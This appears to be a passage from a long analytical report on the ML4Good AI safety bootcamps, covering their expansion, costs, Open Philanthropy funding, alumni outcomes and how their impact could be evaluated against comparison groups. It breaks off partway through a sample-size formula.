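EffiSciences made the same offer to groups in other countries: it would supply teachers, the programme, the notebooks and logistical advice, as Dana and colleagues explained in June 2023. The local group did the rest, which usually meant finding a house, participants and a grant. A French camp then had two teachers for 16 to 20 trainees, so EffiSciences had to lend only a couple of people to start a camp abroad.

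EffiSciences looked for places where people were already interested in AI safety but nobody had a good way to find the most promising people. Dana and colleagues gave Italy and India as examples. A year later, a participant in the German camp described in *Reflections on ML4Good* also mentioned hopes of reaching India, along with the United States and the Philippines. ML4Good's 2026 calls do not include a camp in any of these three countries, although people from the Philippines attended the Singapore camp.

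Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner worked with EffiSciences on the first German camp. The camp had its own website and email address, but ML4Good advertised a programme for it that was similar to the French one.

ML4Good's call for the first UK camp shared much of its wording with the German one, which probably explains why it did not match the course that participants later described. Copying the material made camps quick to start, but somebody still had to keep each country's version up to date.

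### A central organisation with two employees

Under this arrangement, every new group had to learn for itself how to rent a house, recruit participants and apply for money. In its first UK call, ML4Good said it was working to make the camps easier to run and to give organisers more support. When Oliveira joined, the organisation had just gone from managing one camp at a time to operating full-time. It had made this change by January 2025, when Open Philanthropy made a grant to ML4Good in its own name.

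The two full-time employees were Oliveira and a colleague called Nia, probably the Nia Gardner who had helped organise the first German camp. With them and its contractors, ML4Good planned to run more camps in 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

Central staff can reuse a budget, an application form or a list of teachers from one camp to the next. Contractors also make it easier to vary the number of camps from year to year, because ML4Good does not have to pay them between camps. The weakness is that much depends on two people. Oliveira had left by the time Gaspar published their interview, though the team considered her answers still current.

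### Regional admission

ML4Good assigns applicants to a camp by where they live, not their nationality, to reduce travel and build regional communities. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian participant who lived in Germany.

The countries eligible for each camp have changed from season to season. According to *Apply to the ML4Good in June!*, a notice for students at the Polytechnic University of Valencia (UPV), the June 2024 camp was for university students from France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Sweden. The following spring, *ML4Good West & Central Europe* (carolinaollive, 2025) listed 19 countries for the western camp, ranging from Iceland to Malta, and 21 for the central one, including Greece, Russia and Ukraine.

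Germany was on neither list, and a reader asked whether this was a mistake. ML4Good replied that it would accept people from Germany. It still expected to run a camp there by the end of the year but had not decided. The rule could therefore have excluded people from Germany for a season because of a camp that might not happen. ML4Good has since published an eligibility checklist and advises people who are unsure about their region to apply anyway.

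Outside Europe, one camp can serve a very large region. The Colombian camp was for all of Latin America. The 14 participants in Singapore came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan, according to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*. People this spread out cannot easily meet each week after they go home. The argument that camps build local communities is stronger for Brazil, where the organisers credited the camp with four new or revived local groups.

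The rule also makes someone's chances depend partly on where they live. A strong applicant in a region without a camp can only register interest and wait. An applicant elsewhere may face less competition than they would in Western Europe, because ML4Good fills each camp from a separate pool. This is reasonable if the aim is to start AI safety communities in new places. If the aim is to find the few people most likely to do important work, as Dana and colleagues advised in 2023, a worldwide competition would make more sense, though travel would cost more.

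### What a local partner contributes

A partner's first contribution can be to receive grant money. Open Philanthropy paid LAIA through Effective Altruism Geneva, and made its German and British grants to Effective Altruism Germany and Dandelion Labs. This arrangement mattered most before ML4Good received grants itself.

Partners also know the area and its people. In Singapore, Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub coordinated the camp, and another helper, Jia Yang, hosted the second day at her place. For Brazil, ML4Good worked with the Condor Initiative, which runs its own AI safety camps, and for Colombia, it worked with AI Safety Colombia.

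Condor Camp, one such partner, reported in a funding request on Manifund that it had run three camps for Brazilian university students as well as the ML4Good camp for Latin American students. For a separate camp in South Africa in November 2024, the team planned to recruit through leading universities, take advice from local organisers and adjust its selection process based on their feedback. It expected a group in Cape Town to keep in touch with participants afterwards, point them to opportunities and hold them to their plans.

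ML4Good's central staff have the least time for this kind of follow-up. A local group can keep meeting participants long after the visiting teachers have left, which may matter more to a beginner than another day of lessons. But this only works where a capable group already exists. In a country without one, ML4Good has to find organisers before it can recruit participants.

South Africa had such a base when ML4Good announced its camps there. Participants in Condor's 2024 camp had founded AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. According to *Spring '26 bootcamps*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, ML4Good's partner there was AI Safety South Africa. The listing's text is machine-written, so it is weaker evidence than an announcement by either organisation.

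### Applicants, dates and teachers

Each additional camp needs its own applicants. At 130 to 150 applications per camp, 12 camps a year would attract about 1,600 to 1,800 applications. Interviewing 40 people per camp for 15 minutes each would take 120 hours across all 12 camps, not counting the time spent reading written applications. If ML4Good adds camps without reaching more people, it will have to accept weaker applicants or leave places empty.

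Oliveira called marketing a "huge pain point", especially as the number of camps grew. Local partners help because they have their own mailing lists and university contacts. But university contacts mostly reach students, and ML4Good now also wants people with years of work experience.

ML4Good's requests for help may not reach far beyond its usual circle. In its spring 2026 call, it told effective altruists that referrals were among the most useful ways to support it. That summer, it asked readers to post a short notice in their Slack and Discord groups. A friend's recommendation takes little effort and may be a good sign of motivation, but people tend to recommend others who already share their interests.

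Two central employees also cannot be at every camp when dates overlap. In spring 2026, five of the six announced camps overlapped with at least one other. The two South African camps had identical dates and began before the Western Europe camp was due to end. The governance camp in Lyon overlapped with a technical camp in Central Europe for most of a week.

Two camps at the same place can share a cook, an organiser and guest speakers, so the South African plan may have saved work. The Lyon and Central Europe camps were harder to combine. The autumn schedule avoided this problem by leaving at least three free days between camps. ML4Good did not give a reason for the gaps, but they would let the same staff and equipment move from the UK to France and stay there for the season.

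Finding teachers is harder than finding free dates. Each camp has one lead teacher and two to four assistants, so 12 camps a year have 12 lead and 24 to 48 assistant positions. Some people can teach several times, but those with jobs in AI safety may have only one free week. In its summer 2026 call, ML4Good presented teaching to them as a break from routine and "8 days away from their day-to-day".

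Before the first UK camp, EffiSciences could supply experienced teachers for almost every camp. That became impossible as the number of camps grew, so ML4Good trains new lead teachers by having them co-teach. The extra teacher makes a camp more expensive at first, but a trained local teacher can later save the cost of flying someone in.

### What a camp costs

The camps Oliveira described in 2025 cost between €22,000 and €40,000, and all cost more per participant than EffiSciences had estimated in 2023. These figures come from the organisers rather than from published accounts.

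| Camp | Total | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiSciences' estimate, 2023 | About €18,000 | 20 | €900 |
| Cheapest example, 2025 interview | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Average, 2025 interview | €30,000 | 20 | €1,500 |
| Most expensive example, 2025 interview | €40,000 | 26 | About €1,540 |

The most expensive camp cost only slightly more than average per attendee. It was planned for 30 participants, and if all of them had come at no extra cost, the cost per person would have fallen to about €1,330. A camp for 14 people, like the one in Singapore, would cost more than €2,100 per person if its total cost were the average €30,000.

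Paying teachers, assistants and a cook is the largest expense, followed by the venue. A larger group needs more assistants and a bigger house, so the total cost rises even if the cost per participant falls. Oliveira said renting space was very expensive in the UK and much cheaper in Brazil and Colombia. She expected the planned Canadian camp to cost more than average.

The rise in cost since 2023 probably comes mostly from paying people. EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers, while ML4Good hires its teaching teams on contract. Inflation in Europe was far too low over those two years to explain an increase of two-thirds. The higher figure may be closer to what the camp would always have cost if everyone had been paid. Paying staff also makes the camps easier to sustain, since ML4Good cannot expect people to work unpaid for a week or more several times a year.

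These totals exclude most travel costs because participants buy their own tickets. The organisers of the first German camp promised to pay the travel costs of anyone who could not afford them. Under the later limit of €180 per person, supporting all 20 participants would add at most €3,600.

Condor's South African camp cost $61,004 for 24 people, or about $2,540 each. Without the nearly $11,000 spent on travel and transport, it cost about $2,090 each, still more than the roughly $1,600 to $1,700 for ML4Good's average camp at 2025 exchange rates. Venue and catering made up 62% of Condor's spending. A camp in a country with lower wages may therefore still be expensive if the organisers use a hotel or conference centre and fly in speakers.

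### From grants for single camps to a two-year budget

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAIA, via Effective Altruism Geneva | Not stated | $21,092 | A ten-day camp |
| EffiSciences | After January 2023 | $205,000 | Student projects on AI, biological risks and climate change |
| Effective Altruism Germany | For the 2024 camp | €53,000 (about $57,000) | ML4Good in Germany |
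| Dandelion Labs | Not stated | £82,300 ($104,803) | Two ML4Good UK camps |
| ML4Good | January 2025 | £114,504 (about $140,382) | In-person camps |
| ML4Good | After January 2025 | £709,496 (about $954,911) | In-person camps over two years |

Open Philanthropy recommended all six grants. The $205,000 it recommended for EffiSciences covered much more than the camps, so it does not show how much the French camps received. Open Philanthropy had also given support in June 2023, before the first German camp, but its description of the later German grant does not give the amount.

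The British and German grants were both above €40,000, the highest cost Oliveira gave for a camp so far. Open Philanthropy's £82,300 comes to £41,150 per UK camp, or about €48,000, and the German grant was €53,000. Grants can differ from spending, and the hosts may have used some of the money for their own staff, travel support or a reserve. Even so, the figures fit Oliveira's impression that camps cost more when separate groups organised them one at a time.

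The January 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy would pay for four or five average camps, fewer than half of the 12 ML4Good planned for that year. The next grant, also listed by the foundation Good Ventures, was about six times as large and makes up three-quarters of the $1.28 million in the table that was specifically for ML4Good camps.

At about €1.15 to the pound, the two-year grant is worth roughly €410,000 a year. Twelve average camps would cost €360,000, leaving €50,000 for everything else, which is probably too little for two full-time salaries if the camp budgets do not already include them. With 11 camps, the number ML4Good had announced or expected for 2026, €80,000 would remain. Oliveira declined to give the annual budget, so ML4Good may have other income, but this grant alone is large enough to pay for most of the programme.

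### Dependence on one main funder

Because the camps are free, ML4Good has no fees to fall back on if a grant ends. It also seems to keep little in reserve. Oliveira said that the organisation did not "sit on money" and spent it quickly, which is efficient but could leave it short if a grant arrives late. She had no complaints about the availability of funds, but the funder was increasing its support at the time.

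A change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could also affect the jobs that participants hope to get. In February 2025 it recommended nearly $3 million for GovAI, which hires and trains people in AI governance. If Open Philanthropy reduced its AI safety spending overall, ML4Good would have less money and its alumni would have fewer places to apply. A second funder from the same circle would offer only limited protection, since it might respond to the same events in the same way.

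Relying on one major funder may also limit whom the camps can serve, because it gives the organisation good reason to stay close to the purpose that funder has agreed to support. Open Philanthropy describes both of its direct grants as helping "early-career professionals", while ML4Good now also seeks people late in their careers. Nothing in the grant descriptions suggests that Open Philanthropy objects to this.

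The arrangement helps a very small team. A two-year grant lets ML4Good book houses and teachers further ahead than a grant for a single camp, and applying to one funder takes less time than applying to ten. Open Philanthropy also knows the field well enough to compare ML4Good with other training programmes. Its decision to give much more money suggests it was satisfied with the earlier camps, although the public grant descriptions contain no assessment of their results.

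ML4Good could cut its costs fairly quickly. It rents its venues and hires most of its staff for individual camps, so a smaller budget would mainly mean fewer camps. Some local partners could also raise money themselves, as the Swiss, German and British hosts did. The Condor Initiative committed $50,000 of its own to the South African camp before asking donors on Manifund for another $25,000. But the early ML4Good hosts' known grants also came from Open Philanthropy, so a return to local fundraising would not by itself bring in a new funder.

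## What do alumni go on to do?

More than 300 people had attended an ML4Good camp by August 2025, according to the organisation's job advertisement *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025). ML4Good had held 15 camps by then and expected to hold nine in all of 2025, fewer than the 12 Oliveira had mentioned to Gaspar. With the 11 from earlier years, that would make 20 camps and about 400 alumni by the end of the year.

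The organisers have tried at least twice to tally what alumni do next. EffiSciences did so in 2023 for the first two French camps, and ML4Good later surveyed its alumni for an impact assessment it published in 2026. The other evidence is mostly employers' names and a few participants' own accounts.

### The first 36 participants

In June 2023, Dana and colleagues reported that 16 of the 36 participants in the two French camps, or 44%, were "now highly involved in the field". They did not say what the other 20 were doing.

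Participants did not need a job in the field to count as "highly involved". The organisers seem to have used the phrase as loosely as "highly engaged", their label for 43 people from all of the unit's activities. That label covered studying, blogging and leading course discussions as well as internships and policy work. Dana and colleagues gave no breakdown of the 16 "highly involved" participants, so many or very few of them could have held paid positions.

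The same post gives a somewhat narrower figure of 30 students, out of the 700 the unit had reached, who were already orienting their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. The total of 43 is larger partly because it seems to include the unit's own founders and volunteers. But "orienting" a career could mean little more than choosing different courses.

The count was also early, since EffiSciences was founded in January 2022. Even the first participants had been home for less than 18 months, and many were probably still students. Some may have found jobs in the field later, and others may have lost interest. The collapse of the Lovelace study groups shows how quickly interest could fade. Most of the groups' 20 members had been to a camp, so at least 11 of the 36 camp participants had joined one, and they would all have counted as highly engaged at the start.

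EffiSciences produced these figures itself. With only 36 alumni to follow, the organisers probably knew most of them personally and could notice work that a questionnaire would miss. But they were raising money when they published the figures, which gave them a reason to be generous in doubtful cases. Outsiders cannot check those decisions because the post does not specify how much work a person had to do to be counted.

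### Why 16 people became 7.4

The organisers estimated that the two camps produced 7.4 counterfactual full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. This is smaller than the headcount because part-time work counts as a fraction and the organisers meant to include only work that people would not have done without EffiSciences.

For example, if a graduate spends half of each week on AI safety and the organisers believe half of that work would have happened anyway, the graduate adds 0.25 to the total. The actual average for the 16 highly involved participants was 0.46.

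That average could describe different groups. The 16 might have worked a little under half-time, with the organisers crediting all of it to the camp, or nearly full-time, with the organisers crediting about half. Dana and colleagues did not publish their estimates for individuals, and their explanations of the measure do not quite agree. They defined it as work done because of EffiSciences, but they also described the total of 23 for all activities as the time that the 43 people spent working. Read literally, the second description would include work that people would have done anyway.

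The measure was also a forecast, since it covered work in "the coming months". Dana and colleagues nevertheless summarised it by saying that 3.7 new full-time people had started working on AI safety after each camp, which a reader could easily take to mean three or four new employees.

Even so, the measure is better than the headcount, because someone who writes an occasional blog post no longer counts as much as a full-time researcher. It also leaves out some of what the early camps led to. Dana and colleagues said in a note to their table that the numbers would be higher if they had included camps that other groups held with their help.

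### The alumni survey

ML4Good published its later results in response to a critic. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, examined 17 AI safety training programmes, including ARENA, MATS and BlueDot Impact but not ML4Good. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims about alumni. In a comment on the article, ML4Good wrote that it had been "nudged" into publishing its own impact assessment the day before. Until then it had used the assessment only in a funding application.

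In its comment, ML4Good described the assessment's method but did not repeat the results. It chose which outcomes to measure before surveying its alumni. It published the response rate, tried to estimate outcomes for non-respondents, and listed the assessment's limitations. It also calculated a "fully loaded" cost per outcome, which normally includes central salaries and other overheads as well as the house and the teachers.

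The response rate matters because people with good news are probably more likely to reply. MATS had a response rate of 46% in its alumni survey, according to Thomas-Walters. Imagine that ML4Good asked 300 alumni and got the same rate, so that 138 people answered, and that half of those who answered worked in AI safety. That would be 69 people. The true share among all 300 would then depend on the 162 who did not reply:

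| Assumption about people who did not reply | Alumni working in AI safety | Share of all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None of them do | 69 | 23% |
| They are half as likely to as those who replied | About 110 | 37% |
| They are just as likely to | 150 | 50% |
| All of them do | 231 | 77% |

An organisation can narrow this range by looking up the public profiles of people who didn't reply, or by checking whether people who replied only after several reminders did less well than those who replied at once. ML4Good has an advantage because participants agree in their applications to answer later surveys, though they could easily forget this a year later.

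Choosing the outcomes in advance guards against organisers looking at the answers and then picking whichever definition of success gives the best figure. ML4Good fixed its definitions before the survey but after the camps, when its staff already knew how some alumni were doing. This protects less well than setting the definitions before a camp starts, though none of the 17 programmes in the audit had done that either. ML4Good also had no comparison group and said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

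Programmes define their outcomes so differently that ranking them by percentage makes little sense. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters could find no definition of such a role. LASR Labs, a research programme, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. EffiSciences' figure of 44% falls between the two, but it includes people who were only studying. BlueDot's students may also have spent a few hours a week on an online course, while ML4Good's spent ten days at a bootcamp.

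### Employers that ML4Good names

ML4Good's advertisements for jobs and camps list some of the places its alumni have gone. The advertisements don't give the number of alumni who went to each, so these places are best read as examples.

| Next step | Named in early 2025 | Named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and other roles | European AI Office, CeSIA, SaferAI, ORCG | UK AI Safety Institute, European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI, Centre for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute |
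| Internships | Redwood Research, Timaeus, Mila | No separate list |
| Further programmes | MATS, Pivotal | No separate list |
| Local groups | Four in Latin America | No separate list |

The first column of names comes from ML4Good's advertisement for a teacher for its first governance camp. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees the most general AI models under the EU AI Act. ORCG, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, works on global catastrophic risks in the Spanish-speaking world. The names for 2026 come from two calls for applicants. ML4Good listed the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in the spring call and replaced it with the Future of Life Institute in the summer call. The UK AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

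ML4Good has named eight organisations where alumni have taken jobs or other roles, counting the AI Office as part of the Commission. Its lists would be accurate even if each organisation had taken only one person, for a total of eight out of more than 300 alumni. The real number may be much higher, and ML4Good did write of "some" alumni in such roles. But the names mainly show that people can reach well-known organisations after a camp, and an applicant can't tell from them how likely that is.

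Two of the eight employers have close links to EffiSciences, since Segerie directs CeSIA and Campos founded SaferAI. Alumni who work there have jobs in the field, but they may have got them through people they met at or around the camp, which is partly what a camp is for. A job at the British institute or the Commission is better evidence that employers outside this circle value alumni.

It's also unclear whether a "role" at MATS in ML4Good's 2026 calls means a staff job or a fellowship of a few months. Some alumni have been fellows there, and others may work there as staff. In early 2025, ML4Good listed MATS as a further programme, next to Pivotal, which runs research fellowships. A year later, it put MATS in the same list as the Commission.

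All 11 camps covered by the early 2025 list were technical, yet the four employers on it work mainly on policy, risk management or field-building. The three research organisations appear only under internships. This may reflect the shortage of research positions that EffiSciences complained about in 2023. It also fits accounts of technically trained participants who became interested in governance at a camp. Alumni at these employers may still use their technical training, since the AI Office needs people who can test models and SaferAI needs people who understand how companies build them.

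### Fellowships, study and local groups

Many alumni need another programme before they can get a job. A participant in the 2024 German camp wrote in *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* that a lot of people applied to programmes such as MATS afterwards or formed teams for hackathons. An application takes a few evenings, and most applicants to a selective fellowship will not get in. ML4Good said in early 2025 that "many" alumni had gone on to further programmes, but gave no figures for applications or places.

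People also move between categories. Someone might attend MATS the year after the camp and join a research organisation the year after that. Adding up ML4Good's interns, fellows and employees would count this person twice, while a survey of current work only would count them once and omit the fellowship.

Further study is the hardest step to classify. Most participants at the September 2024 UK camp had just finished their degrees or were about to, according to *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*. A student who changes thesis subject after a camp may have made an important career decision, but will not appear in a list of employers for years, and ML4Good's lists have no category for such students. Under EffiSciences' broad definition, the same student could have counted as highly engaged immediately.

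Local groups are easier to check. ML4Good credited its July 2024 camp in Brazil with four groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil, including one at the University of São Paulo. It described them as "created and reactivated", so some had existed before. By April 2025, ML4Good was working with AI Safety Colombia on the Colombian camp. If that was the same Colombian group, it had gone from a plan made at one camp to helping run another in about nine months. LAIA had done much the same in Switzerland after the first French camp.

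Some alumni can also come back to teach. In its 2024 call for partners and assistants, ML4Good said that past assistants had come to understand the material better by teaching it. It recommended the organiser's job to people who wanted to find out whether operations or community-building suited them. Either job is a natural next step for a recent participant, though ML4Good did not say how many of its assistants were alumni.

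This complicates counting outcomes. ML4Good considers an alumnus who starts a group or teaches at a camp to be working in AI safety, along with anyone that alumnus later recruits to organise something. If most of these people only trained others, the number of "highly involved" people could grow for years while hardly anyone did research or worked on a law. Dana and colleagues included leading courses in their definition, so it would be useful to know what share of the 16 are field-builders.

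### Four participants' plans

Four participants have described what they had done before a camp and what they planned to do next. Two attended the 2024 UK camps, and the other two wrote *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* and *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*.

| Participant | Before the camp | Plan at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Master's student, UK, March 2024 | Close to finishing a two-year AI degree; had read two AI safety courses | Learn more about governance and look for ways to contribute technical knowledge |
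| Software engineer, UK, September 2024 | A few years in the job; a BlueDot course and about two years of interest as a hobby | Keep writing with a group from the camp and choose an area to work in |
| Participant in Singapore, September 2025 | Unsure whether to enter the field, or how | Spend more time on AI safety, perhaps starting with an introductory project or field-building |
| Project manager, Lyon, May 2026 | Mid-career, with no machine-learning background | Apply for the Talos Fellowship and write more in public |

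All four wrote soon after their camps, so they could report only their plans. Each had taken one step forward, such as reconsidering a field they had ruled out or learning of organisations they hadn't known about. Dana and colleagues hoped for these changes when they wrote about starting careers, but a person could make all of them and still be in the same job three years later.

Three of the four had planned to publish their accounts, so they had kept at least one commitment after returning home. It was one of the easier ones, since publishing a post doesn't require a successful application.

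*Reflections on ML4Good*, by a German participant, is similarly cautious about what readers should expect. It says they might leave with ideas for where to go next, a better sense of their interests and friends who would hold them to their plans. Finding out how many people carry out those plans would require surveying participants a year or more later, preferably the same people more than once.

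### A few people may account for most of the results

Counts such as 16 out of 36 give equal weight to everyone who passes the threshold, but ML4Good's organisers expect participants' impact to be uneven. In another comment on Thomas-Walters's article, someone who works with ML4Good wrote that the organisation runs a camp mostly for its three best participants. In a group of 15, they expected those three often to have more impact than the other 12 combined, though they called this a rough estimate from circumstantial evidence. Dana and colleagues had given other field-builders similar advice in 2023.

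If they are right, two or three of the original 16 may have done most of the useful work, and the percentage of alumni with jobs is a poor measure of what a camp achieved. One person who improves how the AI Office tests models could matter more than ten who write blogs. The named employers would then deserve more attention, even though there are few of them, but ML4Good would have to say what its alumni do there.

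ML4Good could trace everyone who attended one camp two or three years ago, including those who left the field. With about 20 people per camp, one member of staff could probably do this in a few weeks. Stories of the most successful alumni would not be enough, because almost any programme with 300 graduates can find a few impressive ones.

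## Would alumni have entered the field anyway?

ML4Good asks applicants to have taken a first step into AI safety and to have a next step in mind, so some of the people it admits would enter the field without a camp, through another course or by applying for jobs. The camp's effect on them is the difference between the career they have and the one they would have had without it. Evaluators can't observe that second career, so they have to estimate it from similar people who did not attend.

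Laura Thomas-Walters, whose 2026 audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, set two conditions for counting an alumnus's job as growth in the field: that the person would not have got the job without the programme, and that the employer would not otherwise have filled the post with someone equally good. A list of alumni and their employers provides no evidence on either condition.

### How career records can mislead

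Training programmes choose people who already want to do the work. When MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considered this possibly the most important finding in the survey, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to find their own way into the field. All ML4Good participants attend without a stipend, but giving up a week is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a summer.

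In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin examined a programme in which volunteers work on research projects. They cautioned that its participants were already interested in AI safety, so those who seemed to advance a lot afterwards might have done so without the programme. This selection effect is probably at least as strong at ML4Good, which chooses applicants largely for their motivation and plans.

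Asking alumni what the programme did for them only partly solves the problem. In the MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and combining the two answers hides how many people chose it. Alumni can only guess what they would have done without a programme, and those who enjoyed it may give it too much credit.

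Surveys also miss some alumni more than others. Generation, a charity that trains people for jobs, has found that graduates without work are somewhat less likely to answer its follow-up questions, because they are discouraged or have less to report. It gets answers from at least 93% of the graduates it contacts in the first year, 73% after one to two years and about 55% after two to five. Response rates are therefore lowest in the years most useful for studying lasting careers. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 replies to a 2025 survey, describes its sample as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

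Displacement would remain a problem even if every alumnus replied. Suppose an institute has one vacancy and two equally good finalists, one of whom attended ML4Good. If the institute hires the alumnus, ML4Good can report a placement, but the institute has no more staff than it would have had anyway. The field gains a worker if the other finalist takes an AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, but not if they return to software engineering.

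An alumnus who creates a new position does not displace another candidate. The local groups that ML4Good credited to its Brazilian camp may be examples, although much of the work in such groups is unpaid. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to studying displacement. It had reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

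### The 2026 audit

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes she audited. She used AI to search for their published results and checked every figure against the original page. The 17 programmes ranged from BlueDot's online courses to fellowships such as MATS and Talos, but did not include ML4Good.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
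|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A cost per outcome that included overheads | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

These programmes all score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could have compared its alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Thomas-Walters estimated that funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes, so it is hard to blame cost for the lack of even one comparison.

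The audit covered only public material, so a programme with a careful private analysis would have scored no better than one with no analysis. ML4Good's own analysis was private until it published its assessment. By its own account, it now meets the last three standards in the table. At most one of the 17 programmes could have met all three, since only one had published a full cost. ML4Good's reporting is therefore at least as complete as that of any programme in the audit, but ML4Good still has no comparison group.

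AI Safety Camp was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It is also one of the less well-funded programmes, with an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The assessment was not wholly independent. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that both directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp, and that the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication.

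### Urgency, scarce evaluators and private assessments

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the most detailed reply. He expected artificial general intelligence within a few years and thought every cohort mattered. In his view, admitting weaker candidates for an experiment would waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and choose their own fellows. He also pointed out that the most valuable results, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

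These are reasonable objections to a randomised trial, in which chance would decide who gets a place. Another commenter had suggested that MATS run one for a single round. The objections are much weaker against Thomas-Walters's proposal to look up past applicants. This would not change any admission decision, and the waiting time has already passed for ML4Good's 2022 to 2024 applicants.

Kidd also doubted that outsiders could do the work well. These programmes aim to make a catastrophe less likely, which nobody can measure directly, and people in the field disagree about which work helps. Some think reinforcement learning from human feedback, which ML4Good teaches, has improved safety, and others think it has done harm. An evaluator would need to understand such disputes, and Kidd observed that AI safety grantmakers were already struggling to hire people who did. Another commenter answered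 that measuring a programme's effect and judging the value of AI safety work are different skills. An evaluator can use a complicated definition of success if somebody in the field sets it beforehand.

The shortage of experts is a serious obstacle to finding out whether an alumnus's research reduced any risk. Checking whether the alumnus has a full-time job in AI safety takes only a clear definition and an internet search. ML4Good could therefore compare alumni's employment with that of a comparison group without waiting for experts, but it has not yet done so.

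According to Kidd, some of the missing evidence exists but is unpublished. Open Philanthropy had investigated MATS in detail several times, and he expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Those may include ML4Good, whose grants it increased sharply in 2025. Several commenters wanted the foundation to release these assessments. One also pointed out that a grantmaker's task is to choose the best available grant, not to measure what a programme caused. A funder could reasonably support ML4Good because it had no better option, without knowing how many careers the programme had changed.

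A week of training uses money and time that people could spend elsewhere, and it can discourage participants. One respondent to the MATS survey called the experience slightly negative overall because it left them feeling that they did not belong in the field. These are reasons for evaluation, although one commenter thought it unnecessary, arguing that the programmes obviously work or at least do no harm.

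Other replies were about benefits that a count of placements omits. A programme may bring someone into the field sooner, introduce future co-founders or save employers from assessing hundreds of candidates. Bringing someone in sooner is a counterfactual effect that evaluators can measure. If a camp leads a person to start a year earlier, it has added a year of work, even though the person would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters agreed that screening was a real service to employers, and suggested asking them what they would have spent to find the same person.

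### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

BlueDot Impact published a study with a much better baseline than ML4Good's early counts. It ran an online course on AI alignment in 2022, received 450 applications and made 342 offers. From the application forms and CVs, it judged that only 18 of the people it accepted (5%) were working on AI safety at the time. In January 2024 it surveyed its alumni and checked their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and found that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. It reported this as 37% of the group, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

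BlueDot checked public profiles, which reduced the problem of non-response. It also calculated its result as a share of all 342 offers, so leaving out people who dropped out could not inflate it. BlueDot recorded what people were doing beforehand, so it did not credit the course with the 18 who were already in the field. EffiSciences gave no such baseline when it described 16 of its first 36 camp participants as highly involved.

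The increase of 105 people is still not the effect of the course. BlueDot divided them according to what they had written in their applications:

| Plans before the course | People who later entered AI safety | What BlueDot attributed to the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans | 85 | Found suitable roles sooner and did better in them |
| Had expressed no interest in such a career | 20 | Most would not be in the field without it |

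So BlueDot attributed the career change itself to the course in no more than 20 cases, about 6% of those it had accepted. Its conclusion dropped the word "most" and counted all 20. Dividing people this way is sensible but depends on how they filled in a form. People who did not mention AI safety as a career may have been considering it privately, and those who did may have had only a vague wish that would have faded without the course.

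A before-and-after study also cannot separate a course's effect from that of everything else that happened in those two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI risk became a much more familiar subject, and BlueDot noted that its graduates now had far more opportunities. Some of the 342 people would have moved into the field during those years even without the course. BlueDot could have estimated how many by looking up the 108 applicants who did not receive an offer. If 15% of them had also entered the field, for example, the course would be the obvious candidate to explain most of the increase, but if 30% had, it could explain little of it.

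The cost per person also varies considerably depending on which alumni are counted. BlueDot put its cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. That comes to about £1,200 for each of the 123 alumni in the field, £1,400 for each of the 105 who entered after the course began, and £7,500 for each of the 20 who had shown no interest before.

### Comparing participants with near-miss applicants

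ML4Good could compare its participants with the applicants it interviewed and rejected, which BlueDot did not do. It typically interviews about 40 people for a camp and accepts 20. The other 20 wanted to attend, lived in the right region and submitted a written application good enough to earn an interview, so they are much more like the participants than a random group of graduates would be.

The organisers would first define the outcome, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Someone who did not know who had attended would then check the public profiles of both groups. ML4Good should group applicants by the original decision, even if a rejected person got into a later camp. Otherwise the comparison group would lose some of its most persistent people, which would exaggerate the camp's effect. ML4Good would also have to protect the applicants' data, because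 people supplied it for an admission decision and may not expect the organisers to follow their careers. Thomas-Walters recommended asking for consent on future application forms.

A comparison of this kind needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is roughly:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

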